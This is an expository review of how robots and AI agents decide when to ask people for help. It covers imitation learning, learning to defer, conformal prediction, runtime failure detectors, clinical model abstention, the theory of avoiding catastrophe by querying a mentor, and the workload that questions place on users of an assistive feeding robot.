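The robots placed 80% more rings with ThriftyDAgger than with the next best method, and the participants found 58% more pairs. Participants rated ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger about equally on the NASA-TLX questions about mental demand and frustration, and both clearly better than the other two methods. They complained that SafeDAgger kept requesting help in nearly identical situations, and found it tiring to follow three robots at once. The participants were few and young, and the robots were simulated.

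The burden measure in the table counts interventions but not the time a person spends watching between them, so it understates the demands of any method that requires constant watching. HG-DAgger and LazyDAgger have almost the same burden, although LazyDAgger left people time for a card game and HG-DAgger left them none.

### Learning when the person would do better

ThriftyDAgger's tests concern only the agent's own chance of failing. In learning to defer, a model is trained to predict when an expert would do better. Let a(x) be the chance that the agent is right about case x, h(x) the chance that the supervisor is right, and c the cost of a call on the same scale. The agent should hand over the case when

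h(x) − c > a(x)

For example, suppose an agent has a 70% chance of reading each of two scans correctly. The radiologist correctly reads 95% of scans like the first and 72% of scans like the second, so the expected gain from asking is 0.25 for the first scan and 0.02 for the second. If c is 0.05, only the first is worth the radiologist's time. A simple confidence threshold would treat both scans alike. For c, LinUCB-QG, the rule in Banerjee and colleagues' feeding robot, uses a prediction of the user's workload, which it weighs against the expected gain.

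To learn such a rule, developers need past cases with a known right answer and a record of what the expert decided. Some methods train the agent and the deferral rule together, so that the agent can specialize in cases that experts find hard. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) uses a simpler method. BERT, a fairly small language model, classifies clinical text, and a logistic regression learns to predict its errors from texts labeled by whether BERT got them wrong. These errors are rare, so the training gives them extra weight. In texts about the side effects of drugs, explicit wording such as "caused by" suggests that BERT will be right. Texts whose predicted chance of error is above a threshold go to another model instead of a person. The developers choose the threshold that gives the best combined score, and it is the only part of the rule that reflects the second model's ability.

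A learned rule depends on the experts in its training data. If specialists supplied the record but a junior doctor covers the night shift, the rule still reflects the specialists' h(x). The cases can change as well. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Answer or Defer?* that these methods learn their score from data that resemble the cases they are used on.

### Asking when more than one action is plausible

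Conformal prediction turns an agent's unreliable confidence into a set of plausible answers with a known chance of including the right one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a system in which a language model plans a robot's next step. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to all five.

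Before use, the developers collect N scenarios and mark the right option in each. They score each scenario as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option, so a high score means a poor prediction. Then they choose an acceptable error rate, ε, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. With N = 400 and ε = 15%, the cut-off is the 341st score, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341.

Suppose that score is 0.8. The robot then treats every option with a probability of at least 0.2 as plausible. If the plastic bowl gets 0.85 and the metal one 0.10, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot acts. If they get 0.55 and 0.35, both remain, and the robot asks which bowl the person means.

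The guarantee applies if the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined order. It has a 341/401 chance, or just over 85%, of landing in the first 341, and whenever it does, the right option is in the set. The guarantee holds however poor the model's probabilities are, but a poor model leaves more options in the set, so the robot asks for help more often. For plans with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences, since each action affects what the robot faces next. KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

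The guarantee depends on the person answering correctly and on new cases resembling the calibration cases. Suppose the developers calibrated the robot in a few tidy kitchens and it then moves to a cluttered one, where the right option reaches a probability of 0.2 in only 65% of cases. Scores from this kitchen are no longer equally likely to fall anywhere among the calibration scores and tend to fall near the bad end. The right option is now missing from the set 35% of the time instead of 15%. The robot's behaviour may not reveal this, because it acts on any set with a single option, whether that option is right or wrong.

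The guarantee is also an average over all cases. A system can meet its 85% guarantee while being right about 95% of common cases and 30% of rare ones. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites medical studies which found that conformal guarantees were weaker than they appeared when clinical data shifted, and that declining to answer did harm for under-represented conditions even where the overall calibration error looked small.

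### Detecting failure while the robot moves

KnowNo asks for help before a step begins. Other systems monitor a robot that is already moving and raise an alarm when the task seems likely to fail. *SAFE* (2025) does this for robot models of the same type as π0.5. It reports that a model's internal activity looks similar whenever the robot is failing, even in different tasks, and it uses a small network to turn this activity into a failure score. In simulation, the average AUC was 0.78 on tasks missing from the detector's training and 0.81 on familiar ones.

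*SAFE* and *FailureSpot* (2026) set their alarm thresholds by conformal prediction, using successful runs on familiar tasks. This guarantees a limit on the share of successful runs that set off an alarm, but not on the share of failures that go unnoticed, which is what matters to someone being fed or lifted. Limiting missed failures would require a representative collection of failures, and those are dangerous to produce and too varied to cover.

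Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, reported how often their detector, FIPER, missed failures and how often it raised false alarms. FIPER measures how unfamiliar the camera images are and how widely the robot's possible next actions are scattered, sums each measure over a short time window, and combines the two. They tested it on three simulated and two physical tasks, altering objects and starting positions to provoke failures.

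| Alarm rule | Failures missed | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals high, separate threshold for each moment | 9% | 35% |
| Both signals high, threshold band for the whole run | 28% | 16% |
| Both signals high, one constant threshold | 41% | 13% |
| Either signal high, one constant threshold | 7% | 57% |
| Either signal high, separate threshold for each moment | 0% | 95% |

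The guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover the rule in the first row. If 5% of successful runs exceed the threshold at any given moment, many more than 5% will exceed it at some moment during the run. The rules that are covered had false alarm rates of 13% and 16%, above the intended 1% to 10%, presumably because the test included successful runs in altered scenes, which the guarantee excludes.

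The first two rows differ substantially for the supervisor. If a robot fails in 10 of every 100 tasks, separate thresholds raise about 41 alarms, of which 9 are real, and miss 1 failure. The band raises about 22 alarms, of which 7 are real, and misses 3 failures. Separate thresholds also warn earlier, on average after 30% of the maximum task time instead of 47%. They suit a robot working near someone's face, provided that person can tolerate the many needless stops.

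Other groups let either of two signals trigger the alarm. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does so because one signal is good at detecting dangerous movements and the other gives earlier warning. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which checks for erratic movement and uses a separate vision-language model to spot a robot that moves smoothly but makes no progress on its task. The second kind of failure is easy to overlook, since a robot that keeps wiping the wrong table shows no uncertainty. The work acknowledges that combining detectors can increase false alarms, that other kinds of failure may exist, and that Sentinel detects failures as they happen instead of predicting them.

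The detectors themselves suffer from distribution shift. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested the *SAFE* method on a physical robot amid clutter, new objects and different lighting. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are real. *SAFE* scored 0.41 with one robot model and 0.75 with another. A rule that declares every run a failure would have scored 0.73 and 0.77. The comparison is a little unfair to *SAFE* because more than half of the runs did fail, which raises the rule's score, and because *SAFE*'s scores are averages over nine thresholds, some of them poor choices. Even so, *SAFE* did not perform well enough in these tests to serve as a safeguard.

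Rajaprakash and colleagues address this by adding distracting objects, rewording the instructions, running the robot again, and training and calibrating the detector on those runs too. This raised the scores to 0.54 and 0.81, but with the first model the permanent alarm still scored higher. They say that the method does not restore the conformal guarantee, and that the detector may still fail under disturbances unlike the ones they added.

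### Correcting a surgical robot in words

An alarm can go to another part of the system instead of a person. In 2025, a team led from Johns Hopkins University presented SRT-H, a robot that clipped and cut the duct and artery, a central phase of gallbladder removal. Its upper network uses the camera images to generate a short instruction in plain language, either the next step of the operation or a correction, such as moving the left arm a little to the left. Its lower network turns the images and the instruction into movements.

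The robot's upper and lower networks communicate in sentences, so a surgeon who sees a mistake can speak a correction instead of taking over the controls. The lower network handles the surgeon's sentence just as it handles one from the upper network. The upper network is also trained on corrections, so it learns to issue them without the surgeon when the lower network makes a mistake.

SRT-H successfully operated on eight gallbladders that it had not trained on, without human help. These were pig organs outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing, and no patient would have been harmed if the robot had cut the wrong vessel. Because the robot never failed, the test also can't show whether it would recognise a problem it couldn't correct and call a surgeon in time.

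### Language models that can decline to answer

Clinical language models can be prompted to give a confidence score with each answer, so a clinic could accept every answer above a certain score and send the rest to a doctor. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested this approach with eight openly available models and 3,888 images from brain scans. Each model had to classify whether an image showed a tumour or other gross abnormality and rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

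For patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, no confidence threshold kept the error rate among accepted answers to 5% for any model, even when the researchers chose the threshold using the correct answers. At a permitted error rate of 10%, answers from the best model, Gemma-4-12B, could be accepted for 24.4% of the images, and those from any other model for at most 2.5%. Gemma's average confidence was 97% both when it correctly reported an abnormality and when it wrongly reported one. Its confidence depended on which answer it gave and hardly at all on whether the answer was right. Recalibrating the confidence scores would not help, because the cases would stay in the same order.

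On images from healthy volunteers, by contrast, a model called InternVL2.5-8B was wrong less than 5% of the time, so it met the strict target without referring anything to a doctor. But it missed 58% of the abnormal images from the glioma patients. A hospital that tested its referral rule on healthy people would have favoured a model that rarely reports tumours. All eight models are fairly small, and each was given single images instead of a whole scan, so larger systems may do better. The effect of the patient mix applies more generally, because any model that leans towards one answer will look safe wherever that answer is usually right.

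Language models can also ask for more information before they decide. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models the same 200 partial case records, made from 50 synthetic patients with 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence visible. The models could diagnose, ask for one more fact, or pass the case to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 cases, they did not all choose the same action. Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis for 92% of the complete records, while Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more information on half of the complete records, even though all the evidence was already visible.

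Yang and Wu also measured how the option to ask changed Qwen's diagnoses. When the model could only diagnose or abstain, it made 105 correct and 32 wrong diagnoses and abstained 63 times. When it could ask first and then diagnose or defer, it avoided 14 of the 32 errors but made almost as many new ones in other cases, so the overall rate of wrong diagnoses barely changed. It correctly diagnosed 15 cases where it had previously abstained, but no longer reached a correct diagnosis in 43 of the 105 cases it had got right. Its diagnoses were no more accurate after questions it chose itself (65% correct) than after randomly chosen ones (67%). The cases are synthetic and the study has no independent judgement of when a clinician was needed, but the results do not support the idea that simply being allowed to ask makes an agent safer.

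Even a well-timed handover can affect the person receiving it. *OmniMed-Jev* cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians working without a model. A handover that gives its reason, such as a missing blood test or two conflicting drug records, at least directs the clinician to something they can check.

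## What asking for help can guarantee in theory

KnowNo's guarantee limits how often a robot picks a wrong option. That is enough for errors that someone can correct, such as fetching the wrong bowl, but not for errors that cannot be allowed to happen even once, such as giving a fatal dose. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) work out what can be guaranteed about irreparable errors when an agent learns as it acts and can consult a person. They call any irreparable harm a catastrophe and include serious medical errors among their examples.

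### Chances that multiply

In their model, the agent receives one case after another. For each case, it either acts on its own or queries a mentor and copies the action the mentor shows it. The mentor is an idealised supervisor who answers every query immediately and follows one fixed policy. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent's score is the product of these chances over all T cases, which is its chance of getting through them without a catastrophe.

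An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding failure in each case has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of avoiding failure across 1,000 cases. To raise that chance to 99%, it needs a failure risk of about 1 in 100,000 per case.

Most learning theory adds losses up instead and requires only that the average loss shrink towards zero. Suppose an agent's average risk of catastrophe per case is 1/√T over T cases, which is 10% over 100 cases and 1% over 10,000. By the usual standard, it is learning well. But if it could carry on after each catastrophe, it would cause about 10 catastrophes in 100 cases and about 100 in 10,000. To be safe, the agent has to reduce the total risk over all its cases.

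The agent never observes the chances themselves. A nurse who gives a risky dose and sees the patient recover does not find out whether the danger was one in ten or one in a million. All the agent's learning therefore comes from the mentor's answers, and Plaut and colleagues measure its performance against the mentor's:

regret = log(mentor's chance of getting through all T cases) − log(agent's chance)

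An agent with a regret of 0 is as safe as the mentor, while one with a regret of 1 has 37% of the mentor's chance of getting through safely. The aim is for both regret and the share of cases in which the agent asks for help to approach 0 as T grows.

### More kinds of case than the agent can ask about

Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any algorithm whose share of queries shrinks to zero has worst-case regret that grows without limit. In the worst case, the agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe tends to 0, even if the mentor never causes one. An earlier version of the paper defined regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, and under that definition worst-case regret tends to 1, the highest possible value.

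The proof constructs a world in which the agent fails. Each case is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two possible actions. The proof divides the range into r equal regions and uses a separate coin toss in each to decide which action is perfectly safe, so an answer from one region gives no information about any other. The other action is most dangerous in the middle of the region and harmless at its edges, so the danger never changes abruptly between neighbouring cases.

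Wherever the agent has not asked, it can only guess, and about half of its guesses are wrong. The danger of a wrong guess depends on the width of the region, because danger can rise only gradually from the edges. If λ is the steepest rise allowed, the average danger is λ/(4r). With too few regions, the agent can ask in all of them. With as many regions as cases, wrong guesses become so harmless that regret stays near λ/8 however long the agent works. Plaut and colleagues choose a number in between, r = √(qT), where q is the number of queries. Most regions then never receive a query, and regret is roughly

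(T/2) × λ/(4r) = (λ/8) × √(T/q)

This grows without limit whenever q/T shrinks to zero.

With λ = 1, a million cases and 10,000 queries, there are 100,000 regions, and the queries reach at most a tenth of them. Each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 400,000, which is too small for any hospital to detect by watching outcomes. But the agent guesses wrong about 450,000 times, which leaves it roughly a one-in-three chance of avoiding catastrophe. With a trillion cases and 100 million queries, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

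This is an extreme worst case, because the proof constructs a new, more finely divided world for each T. A real ward does not become more intricate because an agent works there longer, and it may be far more regular to begin with. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in every possible ward, so a developer who expects the agent to ask for help less often over time needs a reason to believe that the right answers in this ward follow a pattern.

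### When the answers follow a pattern

The positive result in the same paper rests on two main assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. The usual measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the family can produce every possible combination of answers. The family "call a doctor if the temperature is above some cut-off" has a VC dimension of 1, because any cut-off that leads to a call for the cooler of two patients also leads to a call for the warmer one. In the world built for the impossibility proof, the safe action can switch in every region, so the VC dimension equals the number of regions, r, which has no upper limit.

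If the VC dimension is finite, the guarantee also requires that cases not be too concentrated. For some fixed σ above 0, no set of cases may be more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be if all cases were equally likely. If an adversary may choose every case, the family instead needs a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that limits how many mistakes the adversary can force. Even the temperature rule fails this stricter condition, although the earlier version of the paper includes a separate algorithm that can handle the rule.

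The other assumption, local generalisation, is that knowledge transfers between similar cases. Write μ(x, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in case x, and π(x) for the mentor's action in that case. Then for any two cases x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ λ × (distance between x and x′)

If the mentor safely ignored a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ignoring a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place is probably safe too. Neither assumption is enough alone, because the world in the impossibility proof satisfies local generalisation, and Plaut and colleagues also prove that a learnable policy does not help without it. The mentor's own chance of avoiding catastrophe must also stay above some fixed minimum. The basic result covers two actions, and an extension covers any finite number, with more queries and more regret.

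The algorithm combines Hedge, a standard learning method, with a rule for unfamiliar cases. Hedge keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and picks one at random for each case, favouring those with more weight. The agent asks the mentor about a small random share of cases, and policies that disagree with the answer lose weight. Before taking the action its chosen policy selects, the agent also searches its stored queries for the most similar case in which the mentor took that action. It acts if that case is within a set distance and otherwise asks the mentor.

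This rule is stricter than an ordinary novelty test because it also matches on the action. A patient may closely resemble dozens of earlier ones for whom the mentor chose rest, but if the agent proposes a sedative, which the mentor has never given to a similar patient, it has to ask for help.

Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the danger of each. When a single number describes each case, the agent can make about 100 mistakes in a million cases, each adding at most about 1 in 10,000 to the risk, or 1% in total. (These figures leave out constants and logarithms.) The agent uses a smaller distance for longer runs. The number of mistakes still rises with the length of the run, but the danger of each falls faster, so the total risk shrinks. A robot meant to work for ten years must therefore ask, from its first day, about differences that a robot on a one-month trial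 could ignore.

### Actions that cannot be undone

A useful agent has to avoid disaster and also do its job. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that earn rewards in environments where one action can permanently rule out others. The paper was published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

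Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it cannot tell which is which. Many earlier analyses avoided the problem by resetting the environment after each attempt, or by judging the agent only on how well it did from the state it had reached. Under the second standard, a robot that drops a patient and causes a fracture can still get a perfect score if it then treats the fracture well. Plaut and colleagues instead compare a run by the agent with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point.

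The proof starts with a method that learns the right answer after every case, and bounds how much worse it does when it sees the answer for only a random share of cases. Adding the rule for unfamiliar cases lets the method avoid catastrophe. The last step shows that the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Because the agent never observes the dangers, its behaviour cannot depend on them, so the guarantee holds simultaneously for every pattern of danger that satisfies local generalisation. Some of those patterns treat straying from the mentor's path as the danger, so an agent that is safe under all of them must stay close to that path and earn nearly the same reward.

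The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero, even with infinitely many possible situations and no resets. But this convergence can be extremely slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the upper bound on queries over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table applies this rate to a million steps, again without constants and logarithms.

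| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Queries in 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 178,000 |
| 10 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 934,000 |

A camera image contains many thousands of numbers, although a good encoding may reduce it to far fewer. Plaut and colleagues state that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They add that their model's agent starts with no knowledge, and that an initial data set could greatly reduce the number of queries. Clinical agents start with training data, so the table is too pessimistic for them, at least where new patients resemble those in the data.

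### Mentors on the night shift

These theorems assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. A feeding robot can wait for an answer with its fork in the air, but a robot halfway through lifting someone out of bed may have no safe way to wait. The theorems also consider only the number of queries, not the effort of answering them.

In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025, published in conference proceedings in 2026), Liaw and Plaut study an agent that can act or abstain but has nobody to ask for help. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while acting gives at most 1 and can be arbitrarily bad. They prove that an agent that tries acting first, without checking how unfamiliar the case is, can face an infinite expected loss. If every case is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can safely learn when acting is better than abstaining, so the agent should always abstain.

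Their own algorithm abstains outside a trusted region around the familiar cases. It acts inside the region, but stops in any part where the results show that acting does harm. It therefore learns partly by causing limited harm, which a hospital's ethics committee might not accept. The algorithm also needs an option that is always safe. Holding still is usually safe for a feeding robot, but if prescription-renewal software abstains for long enough, a patient runs out of insulin.

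The guarantee is only relative to the mentor's performance, so the mentor also has to be good. If a mentor avoids catastrophe in 99.99% of cases, the chance of getting through 10,000 cases without one is 37%, and an agent that copies the mentor perfectly does no better. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no available mentor is almost always safe, perhaps nobody should use such an agent.

Two papers allow for a helper who may be wrong. In *Online Convex Optimization with Sublinear Noisy Probes* (2026), the learner receives a limited number of hints of unknown reliability and learns whether to follow them or do the opposite. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), it learns to correct experts whose errors are regular, such as an expert who overestimates by an amount that depends on a visible feature of the case. Both papers limit ordinary accumulated loss, so the learner can make some errors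 while it finds out how far to trust the helper. An agent can't learn this way when its errors could cause irreparable harm, and if the mentor's answers are its only feedback, it can't discover that they are wrong.

The theorem also requires the mentor's answer to depend only on what the agent itself receives. Supervisors are often most useful when they know something more, like the diner with the weakened jaw. No single policy of the kind in the theorem fits the diner's answers from both before and after the illness, and the agent may keep applying the old answers because an open mouth looks familiar. The same problem arises when nurses on different shifts would handle the same case differently. The theory fits a supervisor who has the same data as the agent but interprets it better, such as the nursing robot's remote operator. If the supervisor knows more than the agent can sense, someone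 has to enter that knowledge into the system, or the agent has to ask even in cases that look familiar.

### Similar pictures, different dangers

The algorithm doesn't need the value of λ, only the distance to the nearest stored case. But distance must be measured so that nearby cases are about equally dangerous. Photographs of two pill bottles, one labelled 5 mg and the other 0.5 mg, may differ in a few dozen pixels, while photographs of the same bottle under white and yellow light differ in nearly all of them. An agent that measured distance in pixels would act on the wrong dose without asking for help, but would ask when only the lighting had changed.

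Plaut and colleagues leave open whether standard novelty detectors measure a suitable distance. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give reason for doubt in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether distances between its internal features could reveal pictures of dogs, which were absent from its training. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training had not required features that distinguish a dog from a cat. In further tests, the features that best revealed one kind of unfamiliar image worked less well for others. Choosing the right distance may therefore require knowing in advance what kinds of unfamiliar input will appear.

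Medical images add further difficulties. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) compared 24 detection methods on 14 medical data sets and found that the method that works best on everyday photographs is likely to do poorly on medical images. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that advanced methods tend to miss changes that affect only an image's appearance. Such misses can matter even when the diagnosis is the same because, as *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out, a change in appearance can hide the detail a decision depends on.

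When the distance measure fails, the agent treats some dangerous cases as familiar, and nothing limits the harm of a mistake in those cases. Hedge may still keep mistakes rare, but even one can be fatal. The proof is still useful because it separates the number of mistakes from the harm each one causes, and a hospital can limit the harm by other means, such as a maximum dose or a weak motor. This is a reason to take seriously Liu and Liu's proposal to restrict machines according to how recoverable their failures are.

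### Answers that go out of date

The model lets the dangers change from one case to the next but assumes that the mentor's policy stays the same. If resistant bacteria reach a ward and the doctors switch to another antibiotic, the agent still has last year's answers stored. The new patients look just like the old ones, so the familiarity rule sends no query. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves a related result about changes that leave no trace in what an agent observes. If the agent neither asks beforehand nor uses feedback afterwards, it behaves the same no matter when the change occurs.

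Developers could include the date in each case, so that stored cases gradually become less similar to new ones and the agent asks for help again. But because new cases would keep getting further from all the stored ones, the share of cases in which the agent asks would no longer shrink to zero.

The algorithm's random queries can also reveal a change, because some of them are about familiar cases. In the theorem, the share of cases queried at random shrinks to zero, so developers would have to keep it above some minimum in a ward where conditions change. Detection can still be slow. If a change affects one case in 50 and the agent asks at random about one familiar case in 100, it will handle about 5,000 cases on average, 100 of them affected, before a query first brings the new answer.

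## The workload of supervising an assistive robot

Theoretical work on asking for help counts an agent's queries but not how tiring they are to answer. The person answering an assistive robot is often the person it is helping, who may be chewing, talking or exhausted. Banerjee and colleagues' feeding robot uses a rule called LinUCB-QG, which asks for help only when the possible gain outweighs the predicted workload of answering. The researchers had to measure that workload before they could predict it.

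### What a question costs

In an online study, a simulated robot interrupted people with questions about food. Fourteen participants had mobility limitations from conditions such as cerebral palsy, spinal muscular atrophy and spinal cord injury, and 89 had none. Three occupational therapists imitated the effects of a stroke by holding one arm against the body and bending the elbow only slightly.

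Each participant went through 12 conditions of five and a half minutes. The questions were easy or hard and came one or two minutes apart. Meanwhile the participant did nothing else, added numbers, or transcribed a video. Some questions were multiple choice, such as naming the fruit in a picture, while others required drawing a box around a strawberry or explaining why the robot had failed to pick up a piece of cantaloupe. After every question, participants filled in a shortened NASA-TLX. Banerjee and colleagues used these ratings to calculate the workload score described earlier, WL (0.4 × mental demand + 0.2 × time pressure + 0.4 × effort).

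The average was 0.40 for the people with limitations and the therapists together, and 0.36 for everyone else. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation of nearly 0.3 in each group. The test seems to have treated 4,977 ratings from 106 people as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. The two groups' questionnaires also differed slightly.

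The researchers then fitted a linear model that predicts workload from recent questions. It divides time into steps of ten seconds:

WL now = γ × WL at the start + weighted features of the question in each recent step + a constant

The features are the question's difficulty, the form of the answer, and the person's other task. Fitting the model to the ratings sets γ, the weights, and the constant.

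The predictions are rough. On ratings held back from training, the model for all participants had a typical error of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.30 for guessing the average every time. Versions that covered the last five minutes predicted no better than one that used only the current ten seconds, so the data show little sign that questions wear people down as they accumulate. But each condition contained only a few questions, so the study could hardly have detected fatigue over a whole meal.

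### Weighing a question against a failed attempt

For each of the six ways of lowering its fork, the robot estimates the chance of success and a margin of uncertainty, which narrows as it gains experience with similar food. It then compares its best option with the runner-up:

G = (runner-up's estimate + its margin) − (best option's estimate − its margin)

G is the most the robot could lose by choosing its favourite if both estimates are off by their full margins in the unfavourable direction. The robot asks its user if

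G > w × WL

where w converts workload into the same units as the chance of success.

Suppose the best option has an estimated chance of 0.70 ± 0.15 and the runner-up 0.60 ± 0.20. The runner-up could be as high as 0.80 and the best option as low as 0.55, so G is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. With w = 0.5 and a predicted workload of 0.4, the threshold is 0.20 and the robot asks. If the predicted workload is 0.6, the threshold is 0.30 and the robot acts alone. The decision changes at a predicted workload of 0.5, so an ordinary prediction error could reverse it in either case.

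The robot asks less often as it gains experience. If both margins shrink to 0.05 and the estimates stay the same, G falls to 0 and the robot stops asking. It also doesn't ask when it is sure that all six options are poor, which makes sense because the user can only choose among the same six.

The workload prediction does not account for much of what the online study varied. In the feeding experiments, the robot assumed a starting workload of 0.5, an easy multiple-choice question and a user with nothing else to do, so it would ask a user watching a film as many questions as a user with no distractions.

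### Nineteen people and three foods

Banerjee and colleagues tested the rule with 19 people and a real robot arm. Each plate held a piece of banana, a baby carrot and a piece of cantaloupe, and the robot had up to three attempts at each. Every participant tried a robot that never asked, one that always asked, and one that used LinUCB-QG. The first two rows of the table are averages per plate, and the ratings are averages per participant.

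| | Never asks | LinUCB-QG | Always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foods picked up, out of 3 | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.68 |
| Questions asked | 0 | 1.74 | 3 |
| Mental demand, from 1 to 5 | 1.24 | 2.26 | 3.03 |
| Effort, from 1 to 5 | 1.24 | 2.24 | 3.03 |
| Change in workload score | −0.02 | +0.21 | +0.39 |

With LinUCB-QG, the robot picked up 26% more food than the robot that never asked questions, and workload rose 47% less than with the one that always asked. Nearly all of that difference in workload comes from asking fewer questions, because each question raised workload by a similar amount, about 0.12 with LinUCB-QG and 0.13 when the robot always asked.

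The rule improves the choice of questions. Its 1.74 questions per plate gained 0.53 of a food compared with never asking, or about 0.30 per question. Asking the remaining 1.26 questions gained another 0.15, or about 0.12 per question. If this pattern held over a meal of 30 pieces, the user would answer about 17 questions instead of 30 and miss one or two more pieces.

Eighteen of the participants had no mobility limitations. They were aged 19 to 31, and two-thirds had used robots before. They answered by voice and had no other task, so the study can't show how the questions would affect someone who was having a conversation or watching television.

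The other participant was 46 and had lived with multiple sclerosis since the age of 19. This person rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort low with all three robots. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that answering was simple, and that someone who often asks for help in daily life may find a robot's questions less of a burden. The participant also said that wearing sensors to measure workload, such as EEG electrodes, would add stress, which supports predicting workload without them. But the low ratings give little reason to limit the number of questions for this user, and a robot that always asked might have been a better choice.

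### When predicted workload keeps the robot quiet

The researchers also ran simulations with three versions of the workload model, each trained on different people. They scored every robot with a formula that weighs success against workload. In the table, success has 70% of the weight:

score = 0.7 × success per attempt − 0.3 × change in workload

| People whose ratings trained the workload model | Foods LinUCB-QG asked about | Its success per attempt | Its score | Score for never asking | Score for always asking |
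|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without limitations | 87% | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.354 | 0.591 |
| Everyone | 67% | 0.503 | 0.376 | 0.343 | 0.359 |
| With limitations, plus therapists | 33% | 0.336 | 0.342 | 0.354 | 0.359 |

The model trained on people with limitations predicted a higher workload for each question, so the robot asked about only a third of the foods. Its success fell to 0.336, compared with 0.292 for a robot that never asks and 0.727 for one that always does. Its score was slightly lower than both of theirs, but the differences are well within the noise of three runs with two test foods.

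Banerjee and colleagues tried eight settings, giving success from 20% to 90% of the weight, and the selective rule, LinUCB-QG, did not score best for this group at any of them. Never asking scored best when success had up to 60% of the weight, and always asking scored best from 70% on. With ratings from people without limitations, who have the least need for a feeding robot, LinUCB-QG scored best at the middle settings, between 50% and 70%.

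The simulation may exaggerate how tiring the questions are. The researchers required every question in the last ten time steps to raise the predicted workload. The build-up is therefore partly an assumption, and the online study offered little support for it. For users with limitations, always asking drove the simulated workload to the top of the scale, but the real participant with multiple sclerosis barely noticed it. The same workload model guided the robot and supplied the workload part of its score, so the score could not reveal errors in the model.

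The formula also adds nothing to the predicted workload when an attempt fails, however frustrating the failure is. A robot that avoids questions to spare its user and then drops the banana three times would still have a low predicted workload. Users with limitations would get fewer questions but also less food, without being asked whether they wanted that trade-off. The weight on success is meant to reflect each user's preference, so a robot could let its user set that weight directly.

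Training the workload model only on people without limitations also works poorly for people with limitations. In another simulation, with 40% of the weight on success, the researchers scored each robot with the workload model for people with limitations. A robot that made its decisions with the model for people without limitations scored 0.27, while one that used everyone's ratings scored 0.37 and one that never asked would have scored 0.42.

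### Whether more autonomy means less work

More autonomy can save a great deal of effort when the robot takes over a part of the task that its user finds hard. *Towards Wearable Interfaces for Robotic Caregiving* (Padmanabha, Majidi and Erickson, 2025) describes seven days in the home of Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and does not speak. Evans wore a motion sensor and steered a mobile robot by moving his head. When he switched on an assistance function, the robot found a named object in its camera image and lined up its gripper with the object. The function controlled only certain joints so that Evans kept a sense of control.

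The assistance cut the time to fetch a canned drink by 70%. Evans's ratings of mental demand and effort both fell by four points on a seven-point scale. He had taken part in many robotics studies and helped to improve this interface, so a new user might gain more or less than he did.

The benefit can disappear in a more complicated task. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (Olatunji, Potenza and colleagues, 2021), 20 people playing caregivers drove a telepresence robot, a video screen on wheels, through a mock apartment to check on an older person. A humanoid robot stood in for the older person. In one mode, participants steered with a mouse while the telepresence robot slowed down near obstacles. In the other, they clicked on a map and the robot found its own way, but they could take over the steering at any time.

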